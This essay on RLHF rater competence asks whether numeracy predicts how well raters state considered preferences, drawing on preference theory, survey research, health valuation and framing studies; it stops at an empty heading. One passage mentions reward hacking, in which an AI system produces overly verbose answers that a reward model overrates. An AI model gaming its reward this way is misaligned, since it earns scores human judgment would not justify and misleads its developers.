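# Rater numeracy and competence in preference-based AI alignment

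## What does a rater's choice measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on human judgments of which output is better. A rater, called an annotator in much of the literature, typically reads a question and two answers, then marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, use them to fit a model that can score any answer, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well.

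Standard practice treats every rater's choices as equally good evidence of what people want. Yet raters can hurry, misread a percentage, or pick an answer when they have no view, and some may do so much more often than others. A rater's competence on a given kind of task is how reliably their judgments match what they would prefer after understanding the options and thinking them over. Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, might predict competence. Researchers do not appear to have tested numeracy directly in people who rate AI outputs, so most of the relevant evidence comes from health valuation, behavioural economics and paid online work.

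### From choices to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the usual procedure into three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions, using questions paired with good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness nobody can easily write down the one correct reply. Comparing two replies is easier, so in the second step raters compare pairs of answers. Developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the third step, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from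 the fine-tuned version. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model trained to raise its scores without restraint tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, which was correct, cautious and much longer, but the recorded choice doesn't show which of those qualities led to the preference.

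The link between choices and scores is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. With a parameter for the rater added, it reads:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, or the underlying quality of the two answers on some common scale, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β expresses how strongly a rater's choices follow the rewards. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time. A rater with β = 3 picks A 95% of the time, one with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random.

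In training, developers use the formula in reverse, inferring the rewards from the choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, and all of them have β = 1, the best estimate of the gap between the two rewards is ln(73/27), or about 1. If they all have β = 0.5 instead, the best estimate is about 2. The choices on a single pair determine only the product of β and the gap, so any estimate of quality depends on an assumption about the raters. The standard formula leaves out β, which amounts to giving every rater the same value. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula and makes the same assumption.

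Liu and colleagues point out that a single β, fixed across all contexts, cannot represent a rater who is highly reliable on some kinds of question and much less reliable on others. Some statisticians have therefore let β vary with the type of question or with the rater's background.

By 2026 human ratings are one source of training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often score answers with an automatic check, such as a test that the code must pass, but these checks do not cover tone, safety or most of what people mean by helpfulness. Elsewhere a capable language model often replaces the rater and picks the better answer at much lower cost. Liu and colleagues report that this AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, but bias in the AI judge can distort the result, and many developers keep some human ratings as a reference point.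 In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when a question has no right answer. Human comparisons also remain in demand for evaluation. Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where people compare models side by side, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Human judgments tend to be hardest to replace on questions with no checkable answer, where the meaning of a rater's choice is also least clear.

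### What the choice should track

Economists and philosophers met this problem long before AI developers did, when they tried to define a person's welfare by what that person wants. People can want things because of false beliefs or passing moods. The economist John Harsanyi therefore separated manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the terms actual and informed preferences instead, and gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron's actual preference is for medicine B, because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, but his informed preference is for medicine A, which would work. Preferring B is a mistake by Ron's own standard, because he wants to get well,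 whether or not a doctor disapproves.

Harsanyi also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences. Some people claim to like something because it is fashionable or sophisticated, and may eventually convince themselves that they do. A rater might similarly claim to prefer an answer only because it sounds learned, and come to believe it.

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it survives when the person confronts it with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. John Rawls looked instead at the conditions under which a person makes a moral judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's considered judgments come from people with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly, and he proposed discarding judgments made with hesitation or little confidence. These conditions apply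 fairly well to rating work. For example, a rater lacks the opportunity to decide rightly when short of time, and the desire when they only want to finish the batch.

A considered preference is what a person would prefer after understanding the options and reflecting without haste or confusion. This is a more modest standard than Harsanyi's. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, from ideal preferences, which they would have only with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. Fumagalli regards the ideal version as untenable and defends the informed one. Considered preferences belong with the informed kind. This is also the practical choice, because developers can give a rater the facts, more time and a second look, but not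 unlimited cognitive ability. Still, Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

### Is there anything to recover?

A harder objection is that the considered preference may not exist. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) starts from an experiment with coffee mugs that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug as a gift and then said which prices they would accept to sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two figures is the mistake.

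Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it depends on an odd model of human beings, in which an inner rational agent with complete and coherent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychology is supposed to explain the distortions, but the model includes no psychological explanation of the rational agent.

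Infante and colleagues' main argument uses the example of Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer who tends to take whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and tastes but no limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a uniquely correct weighting must exist. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he can take whichever is more prominent without making an error of reasoning, so his choice may still depend on the display. A perfectly careful rater comparing two equally sound answers that differ only in warmth could be in the same position, and might lean towards whichever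 appears on the left.

It matters a great deal whether sound reasoning can rank every pair of options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante and colleagues examine, holds that preferences are overall judgments of value and should ignore irrelevant things like position on a counter. He does not claim that reasoning always leads to a judgment. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more for the same quantity has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price.

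Hausman answered that purification needs no inner agent. In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but maintained that there is no general reason to think inner rational agents exist. Fumagalli sides with Hausman. In his view, a preference is informed if it rests on accurate information and fits tolerably well with the person's other preferences. These conditions concern the preference itself, so an economist can apply them without any theory of the mental process behind it.

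Fumagalli's best example is the economist Douglas Bernheim, who counts one option as better than another for a person only if that person never chooses the other when both are available. When choices change with irrelevant circumstances, Bernheim leaves the ranking open, unless the person can be shown to have misunderstood the options. For the mug, this method would give a range of values rather than a single correct price. Bernheim concedes that it yields little when inconsistency is widespread, but Fumagalli thinks such cases are rare.

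I think these replies answer the objection about the inner agent, but they require giving up the idea that every pair of options has a true ranking.

 

When one of two answers contains a factual error that the rater would care about, the rater has a considered preference, and their choice can fail to match it. If two sound answers differ only in style, there may be no definite preference to match, so competence has little meaning. A rater's record on factual comparisons is therefore not necessarily good evidence about their choices on matters of taste.

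### Why two raters disagree

Suppose a user asks whether a drug is worth taking. Answer A says it halves the risk of a stroke. Answer B says it lowers the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Both answers are true and describe the same effect. One rater picks A and another picks B.

Two raters may disagree because they have different values. Both understand the figures, but one cares most that patients take their medicine and the other that patients know how small the benefit is. They would still disagree if they had more time and more facts. Neither is making an error that developers could correct, but developers can decide whose values to follow or build a system that represents both.

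Raters may also have read the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer, one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. These raters are answering different questions, so the sensible remedy is to rewrite the instructions.

The rater who picked A may also have made an error. Perhaps "halves" made the benefit sound large, and he thought B described a much weaker drug. If he would switch to B after learning that both sentences describe the same effect, his choice did not reflect his considered preference. One might expect numeracy to matter most in cases like this.

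Finally, one of the raters may have no preference about how to present medical risks and may click on an answer only because the screen requires it.

The dataset looks the same in every case, with one vote for A and one for B. A Bradley-Terry model with a single reward for everybody cannot separate the four explanations, and adding a rater-specific β does not solve the problem. A rater who consistently applies minority values will keep choosing against the shared reward, so their fitted β will be low or even negative, as if they were careless or perverse. Competence therefore has to refer to the rater's own considered preference, not to agreement with the majority.

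### Answers without opinions

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, and many respondents might as well have answered at random. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People seem to give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers. Even sophisticated respondents can give non-attitudes, since they too meet questions they have never considered.

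The design of a rating screen can encourage the same behaviour. Lambert notes that the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had no option for a tie, so raters always had to favour one answer, and that nearly all developers reduce whatever scale they use to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. A forced guess is then recorded in the same way as a firm conviction. In the PRISM data, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

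The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking in their heads and instead build a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. Later work on framing found that people choose differently when the same fact is presented as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because real considerations go into it. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a rater gave the same neutral AI reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A reader can fairly see the reply as balanced or as evasive, and their impression may depend on the moment.

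Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a constructed preference can be worth training on. If a rater would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, the rater has a weak preference of measurable strength, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent (β times the reward gap equals ln 3, about 1.1). Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating two other patterns the same way. A rater with a non-attitude has no preference for the variation in their choices to reveal, and training on choices that depend on the question's wording or the order of the answers teaches the reward model something it should not learn.

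Slovic's findings are also relevant to the dispute over the inner rational agent. If people build their preferences when asked, they also build them when they reflect. A considered preference is then one that a person would build with care and good information, and would stand by after seeing the question framed in other ways. Reflection will sometimes, but not always, produce a definite preference.

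It is uncertain how far Converse's results apply to rating work. Choosing between two concrete answers is often more direct than taking a position on public policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, but they worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and similar matters.

### Asking again

Since nobody can observe a considered preference, researchers look for signs that a choice reflects one. The usual sign is consistency, meaning that a person gives the same judgment when the same or an equivalent question comes round again. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four versions of the test:

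- Repeat the identical item after some time. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. A change of answer suggests a preference constructed from surface features.
- Reverse the order of the two answers. A rater who always favours the one on the left is probably saving effort.
- Compare related items. A rater who marks down unsupported medical claims in one conversation should do so in another.

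How often a rater gives the same answer in the repeat test depends partly on β. If a rater picks A with probability p and decides afresh each time, the chance of the same answer on two occasions is p² + (1 − p)². In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 1, a rater with β = 1 repeats his answer 61% of the time and one with β = 3 about 91% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin repeats it 50% of the time. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than this. A rater with β = −3, who reliably picks the worse answer, also repeats his answer about 91% of the time, so the test gives some information about how firmly choices follow a criterion but does not identify the criterion.

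A low consistency score also needs careful interpretation, because a competent rater may waver between two very close answers or change their mind for good reasons. Competence requires consistency only where the rater's considered preference clearly favours one answer and has not changed.

A rater can be perfectly consistent without reliably choosing the answer he would favour on reflection. Suppose one rater always prefers the longer answer. He makes the same choice when the pair returns a month later, when the answers swap places, and when someone rewords the question, and he follows the same rule on every related item. But on reflection he would favour the longer answer in only 60 of 100 pairs, because in the other 40 the extra length is padding. His choices therefore match his considered preference 60% of the time. A second rater reads carefully but wavers. She has an 80% chance of picking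 the answer she would favour on reflection, and gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time. A developer who kept the more consistent rater would keep the one whose choices match considered preference less often.

The length rule can also do more damage than wavering, because random slips partly cancel out over many ratings, while a rule that many raters share gives the reward model a simple pattern to learn. Liu and colleagues list overly verbose answers among the known results of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns higher scores from the reward model than human judgment would justify.

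A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may also pass every repeat test, even though his choices measure something other than what the developers intended. To find such raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and checking statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. Fumagalli mentions another kind of evidence that does not depend on repeated choices. Factual questions with verifiable answers show whether a person has understood the options. For the two descriptions of the stroke drug, one could ask the rater how many people in 10,000 would avoid a stroke by taking it. The right answer is one under either description, and a rater who gets it wrong has probably not compared the answers he was choosing between.

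## Does numeracy predict how well people state their preferences?

Numeracy tests contain exercises such as working out how many people in 10,000 a drug would help. The tests are short and easy to score, so if people who do badly on them also tend to report preferences that don't match what they want, developers could easily predict which raters are unreliable. Health researchers and psychologists have looked for this connection in patients, students and survey respondents for more than twenty years. They have found it for some kinds of question and the reverse for others.

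### How researchers measure numeracy

The shortest test in common use, by Lisa Schwartz and colleagues, has three items. People say how often a fair die would come up even in 1,000 rolls, how many of 1,000 ticket holders would win a prize if each has a 1% chance, and what percentage of tickets win if the chance is 1 in 1,000. Isaac Lipkus and colleagues added eight items, most of them easier and about disease. In one, people pick the biggest risk from 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

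Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues (2012), in *Health numeracy in Japan*, gave all eleven items to 300 Japanese adults, who took about five minutes to complete them. Converting 1 in 1,000 to a percentage was among the hardest items, and 73% got it right, compared with 21% of Lipkus's American sample. On the three-item version, 60% of the Japanese sample got full marks. A test that most people pass can identify those who struggle, but it does little to distinguish among the rest.

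The Berlin Numeracy Test has harder questions for this reason. In one of them, a town has 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 500 sing in a choir. Of the singers 100 are men, and of the other inhabitants 300 are men. What is the probability that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir? (It is 25%, because 100 of the town's 400 men are singers.)

On the Subjective Numeracy Scale, people rate their own skill, for example with fractions, and how much they like information in numbers, without solving any problems. Zikmund-Fisher, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Validation of the subjective numeracy scale*, found that these self-ratings were almost as good as an objective test at predicting who would understand and remember risk statistics. Unlike their respondents, an applicant for paid rating work would have something to gain by exaggerating.

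Numerate people also tend to have more schooling and higher general intelligence, so a numeracy score might only reflect these. In *Numeracy and decision making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) concluded that general intelligence did not explain the effects they found. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* cites their work as evidence that numeracy explains differences beyond education and intelligence. However, Peters and colleagues had only a proxy for intelligence, and adjusting for an imperfect proxy removes only part of the influence of intelligence.

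Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind, is a closer rival to numeracy as a predictor. In the usual test item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, and finding it requires both doubting the first answer and solving a small equation, so the test measures arithmetic as well as reflection.

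Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated reflection from calculation by looking at the wrong answers. A person who gives the intuitive answer, 10 cents, has not checked it, while one who gives another wrong answer has rejected the intuition but miscalculated. In their first study, 1,413 people also estimated how likely various events were. Someone was counted as inconsistent if, for example, they gave an 80% chance of driving without an accident for five years and a 40% chance of having one in the same period. Calculation ability predicted consistency on such items, and in a second study it also predicted patience, risk-taking and financial outcomes. Reflection did not improve the predictions once calculation was taken into account. The simple reflection score was not very reliable, which could have hidden some of reflection's influence,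 but the results were similar in a statistical model that allows for measurement error.

### Putting a value on one's own health

The most direct evidence on stated preferences comes from health valuation, where researchers need to know how bad people consider different illnesses to be. They express the answer as a utility, a number that is 1 for full health and 0 for death, and use it to compare the benefits of treatments. There are three standard ways to obtain it:

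- On a visual analogue scale, the person marks a point on a line that runs from the worst state of health to the best.
- In a standard gamble, the person chooses between staying in a given state of health and taking a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. The interviewer looks for the chance of success at which both seem equally good. If that is 90%, the utility is 0.9.
- In a time trade-off, the person says how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten in their present state gives that state a utility of 0.8.

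Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing Values for Health*, used all three methods with 96 women volunteers aged 50 to 79. All had finished high school and 52% had a college or postgraduate degree, but 26% answered at most one of three numeracy questions correctly. Another 37% answered two correctly, and 37% answered all three.

Each woman also rated her own health in words such as "good" or "poor". Women who rated their health higher should presumably also have given it a higher utility, so Woloshin and colleagues calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, 0 would mean no relationship, and a negative correlation would mean that women in worse health tended to give it higher utilities.

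| Method | None or one correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Time trade-off | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| Standard gamble | −0.16 | 0.22 |

Among women with two correct answers, the correlation for the visual scale was 0.50. All three figures for that scale were statistically significant.

The two negative correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of about 25 women (P = 0.54 for the time trade-off and 0.44 for the gamble). These women's answers had no detectable connection with how healthy they felt, which does not mean that less numerate women value poor health more. For the most numerate women, the time trade-off worked fairly well (P = 0.002), but even their result for the standard gamble could be due to chance (P = 0.19). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the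 lowest and highest groups on the time trade-off (P of about 0.02), but could easily explain the gap on the gamble (about 0.16).

The women with low numeracy scores produced the highest correlation in the study, 0.82, when they only had to mark a line. They evidently had a view of their own health and could report it this way, but not in probabilities or years. The 0.82 may be somewhat inflated, because marking a line and rating one's health are nearly the same task. A woman in poor health might also sincerely refuse to gamble with her life or give up a year of it, but such refusals would explain the pattern only if they were much more common among the less numerate women.

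Another check compared women's utilities with their fear of disease instead of their self-rated health. Half of the women used the standard gamble to value three imagined conditions (breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis) and said how much they feared each. Among the most numerate women, 76% gave the lowest utility to the disease they feared most, compared with 35% of the least numerate (P = 0.03), which is close to the one-third expected from random answers.

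This was a small group of volunteers, and the women who failed the numeracy questions may also have been older or less attentive than the others. The larger surveys by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues point the same way. Among 245 people at a veterans' hospital and 1,234 members of an internet panel, those who rated their own numeracy higher were more likely to complete a time trade-off or a person trade-off effectively. (In a person trade-off, people decide how many patients with one condition one would have to cure to do as much good as curing a given number with another.)

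Replacing numbers with words did not reduce people's errors in *Valuing health states* (Oliveira, Agostinho and colleagues, 2018). In a web survey, 243 people in Portugal valued 25 health states, once with a variant of the time trade-off and once by calling the difference between two states "weak", "moderate", "extreme" and so on. They made many logical errors, such as valuing a clearly worse state more highly, and made about as many with the verbal method as with the numerical one. Most of the less numerate respondents had no preference between the methods, while the more numerate preferred the verbal one.

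Values from the two methods agreed more closely for people with higher numeracy. That could mean numerate people report their values more consistently in any format. But one of the two methods was numerical, so mistakes in that method alone could produce the difference. Oliveira and colleagues also doubted whether they had used the right numeracy test, since its questions dealt with probability and the valuation tasks did not.

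### The same fact in other words

Stating a preference well also means not changing it when someone describes the same thing differently. In one experiment by Peters and colleagues, 100 students rated another student's exam performance on a seven-point scale. According to *Reasons to do your maths homework* (Jarrett, 2006), the less numerate students tended to give a better rating when they read that she had answered 74% of the items correctly than when they read that she had answered 26% incorrectly. The wording made less difference to the more numerate students, presumably because they converted one figure into the other without prompting.

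Another experiment compared percentages ("10%") with frequencies ("10 out of 100"). According to slides from Decision Research, the Oregon institute where Peters worked, less numerate people rated the risk 2.5 on average when they saw a percentage and more than 3.5 when they saw a frequency. More numerate people gave average ratings close to 3.8 in both formats. The difference remained after adjusting for intelligence, but the statistics on the slide imply that fewer than 50 people took part.

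Zhu and Feldman's larger, preregistered replication of four of the 2006 experiments supports most of this. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, calls the outcome broadly successful. Numerate people were again less sensitive to whether they read about correct or incorrect answers. The result for percentages and frequencies was inconclusive when Zhu and Feldman divided people into high and low scorers, but clear when they used the full range of scores. The effects were small, however. In the exam experiment, the interaction between numeracy and wording accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, so a numeracy score would be a very poor predictor of how much the wording affects any one person.

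Okamoto and colleagues found a similar pattern in Japan. Their 300 respondents rated the risk of an operation twice, once from its survival rate and once from its death rate. People with full marks on the three-item test gave nearly the same rating both times. Those with lower scores rated the operation about a quarter of a standard deviation riskier when they read the survival rate. This is surprising, since survival sounds reassuring. Perhaps some respondents reacted to seeing a large percentage in a question about risk and didn't take in what it was a percentage of. Education and gender did not predict the effect, even though both were related to numeracy.

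Framing may also work differently in more and less numerate people. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, used five versions of a well-known problem in which people choose between saving some lives for certain and taking a chance on saving everyone. Participants rated the attractiveness of the sure option and the gamble separately, and also said which they preferred. For highly numerate people, the ratings accounted for almost all of the preference between the two. For less numerate people, the wording had a large additional influence. The preferences of numerate people therefore fitted their own evaluations better, but framing can still influence them because the wording can affect those evaluations too.

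### When numerate people do worse

Peters and colleagues also found a case in which numeracy hurts. Some participants rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Others rated the same bet, except that they would lose 5 cents if they didn't win. The second bet is plainly worse, with an expected value of about $1.71 instead of $1.75. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, less numerate people found the two bets about equally attractive, while highly numerate people rated the worse bet substantially higher.

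The usual explanation is that people find it hard to judge whether $9 alone is good or bad. Next to a 5-cent loss it looks very good, and people who habitually compare numbers feel this contrast more strongly. Researchers later found the effect in accountants and actuaries as well as students, and Zhu and Feldman reproduced it. Nobody who saw both bets side by side would choose the one with the loss, so rating it higher is a mistake by the person's own standard, and more numerate people are more likely to make it.

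Numerate people can also violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, more often than less numerate people. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's classic experiments with people of widely varying numeracy. In one of the original problems, most people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the preference should not change. Millroth and colleagues found such paradoxes more often in people with higher numerical ability, because people have to notice and use the probabilities before they can weight them in the way that produces the paradoxes.

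In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,813 American adults during the debt-ceiling negotiations of May 2023. Respondents imagined that 6 million jobs were at stake and chose between two deals. Half of them read that Deal A would preserve 2 million jobs, while Deal B had a one-third chance of preserving all 6 million and a two-thirds chance of preserving none. The other half read the same options described in terms of jobs lost, so Deal A would lose 4 million.

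Among more numerate people, the estimated share choosing the certain deal was 72% when the question was about jobs preserved and 37% when it was about jobs lost, a difference of 35 percentage points. Among less numerate people, the estimates were 63% and 44%, a difference of 19 points. Fitz and colleagues suggest that numerate people draw more feeling from numbers, or focus on the calculation at the expense of the overall meaning.

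Another possible explanation is that the less numerate were more likely to answer at random. Both of their figures are closer to 50%, which fits this explanation, and people who answer at random seem unaffected by framing because their answers don't depend on the question. Fitz and colleagues removed 650 people who failed an attention check, but a single check will not catch everyone.

The problem also differs from the exam experiment, where a reader who converts 74% correct into 26% incorrect can see that the two descriptions are the same. Converting 2 million jobs saved into 4 million lost is just as easy, but it doesn't settle whether to gamble. Both deals save 2 million jobs on average, so a reader can genuinely prefer either the safe one or the risky one, and numeracy doesn't determine which to choose.

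Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a more troubling idea, motivated numeracy. They showed Americans a table of invented results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective if one compares only the largest numbers. Numerate people were better at seeing that it was not. Other participants saw the same figures as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and here numerate people mainly did better when the correct conclusion suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the result than the least numerate did. Kahan interpreted this to mean that people accept a convenient first impression and use their skill to find the flaw in an inconvenient one.

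Attempts to confirm this have had mixed results. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, list several studies in which numerate people judged more in line with their attitudes, two with no clear effect and two with the opposite effect. They also ran two studies in Britain, with 556 and 1,198 participants. Each person evaluated two invented data sets, one showing that stricter rules reduced carbon emissions and the other that they increased them. People were biased towards the conclusion they already favoured, and numerate people were just as biased as everyone else. However, numerate people were better at recognising that the two data sets supported opposite conclusions.

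These British studies arguably test individuals better, since each person saw both results, whereas Kahan's participants saw only one table. But their topic was less tied to party loyalty than gun control is in America. Numeracy seems to help people read data but not to protect them from political bias. It is still unclear whether it makes that bias worse. A high numeracy score would suggest that a rater comparing two answers on a disputed policy understands the figures, but would not guarantee that the rater judges the answers fairly.

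### Is consistency a personal trait?

Numeracy could predict competence only if competence is fairly stable in a person. Economists have studied a version of this question by testing whether a person's choices in different situations could all come from one ranking of the possible outcomes. This is a wider sense of consistency than giving the same answer twice.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, had 1,182 Dutch adults make 25 choices online. In each, a person divided points between two accounts at a given exchange rate, knowing that the computer would pay out one of the accounts, each with equal probability. Suppose that in one round a person can have up to 100 points in the red account or 50 in the blue, or a mixture, and chooses 20 red and 40 blue. In another round the rates are reversed, and the same person chooses 40 red and 20 blue. In each round, the combination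 chosen in the other would have used only 80% of the budget. The first choice implies that the person prefers 20 red and 40 blue to 40 red and 20 blue, but the second implies the opposite, so no single ranking fits both.

The index that Choi and colleagues used measures how much a person's budgets must shrink for all such contradictions to disappear. It is 1 for perfectly consistent choices and 0.80 in this example. The Dutch sample averaged 0.881. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

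People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes. Less educated people scored 2.6 points lower than more educated people, women 2.4 points lower than men, and older people 5.1 points lower than younger people. Scores also varied considerably within each group. They correlated only weakly with how much risk people took (about 0.11), which suggests that the index measures something other than taste.

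Households also had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Adding further controls hardly changed this. Choi and colleagues take the association as evidence of a general ability to make decisions, though a cause they did not measure could also explain it.

A perfect score does not guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point into the red account in every round scores 1, even when red is the expensive account and blue would pay more with the same probability. The rater who always prefers the longer answer presents the same problem. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score that also penalises favouring the expensive account, and the average fell to 0.733.

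Education is only a rough guide to numeracy, but *Who is “Behavioral”?* (Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro, 2012) uses actual mathematics scores. Its subjects were final-year pupils at one school in Chile. Most had been there since kindergarten, so differences in schooling could not explain much. The pupils chose between 250 pesos (about 40 cents) for certain and an even chance of winning a larger sum, and between 500 pesos now and other amounts a week later. For such small stakes, Benjamin and colleagues count it as a mistake to turn down the option with the higher average payoff, or to refuse a large reward for waiting a week.

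Among the 92 pupils in the first study, those with higher mathematics scores made fewer of these mistakes. A score one standard deviation higher raised the probability of a perfect set of choices by about half of its average level for gambles, and by about a third for waiting. In a second study with 81 pupils, the result for waiting held up, but the result for gambles was weaker. Random error may explain part of the pattern, because a pupil who ticked boxes at random would have looked both cautious and impatient on these questions.

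When Benjamin and colleagues asked directly which of two expected values was larger, only 5 of the 81 pupils made any mistake, so inability to do the sums was not the reason. Pupils who are good at maths may be more likely to do the calculation without being told to. In a small experiment with 37 younger pupils, having to write down a reason for each choice made them more patient, which fits this explanation.

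The pupils also decided how much of 200 pesos to give to an anonymous classmate, a choice with no correct answer. Pupils with higher mathematics scores were slightly less selfish and those with higher verbal scores were slightly more selfish, but neither result was statistically significant.

The strongest evidence against a general trait comes from a Chinese supermarket chain. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment much like the Dutch one, in which 1,055 of the chain's regular customers took part. They also calculated the same kind of index from each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over two years. Average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but the correlation between customers' two scores was close to zero. It remained so with three alternative indices.

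Supermarket data are noisy because people buy food for their families, their purchases vary with the seasons, and a change of taste looks the same as an inconsistent choice. Shopping scores from one year barely predicted those from another, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. A measure this unstable can't correlate strongly with anything, so its lack of correlation with the experiment is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests.

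Within an experiment, consistency did carry over somewhat from one task to another. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Consistency in the risky choices correlated at 0.41 with consistency in the social choices and 0.31 with consistency in the food choices, and the correlation between social and food choices was 0.25. But the three tasks looked alike on the screen, so some of the correlation may have come from habits in using it. Of the people who tended to pick a middle option in the risky task, 45% also did so in the social task, compared with 20% of the others. Raters who see the same eight-point scale all day could develop similar habits, which would make them look consistent across topics.

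Chen and colleagues also gave participants seven puzzles from a standard reasoning test. The number of puzzles solved did not predict the consistency index in the experiment or in the shop, but it did predict whether people avoided options that were worse for anyone, whatever their attitude to risk. As with the Chilean pupils, ability mattered most when one option was objectively better.

### Comparing answers without numbers

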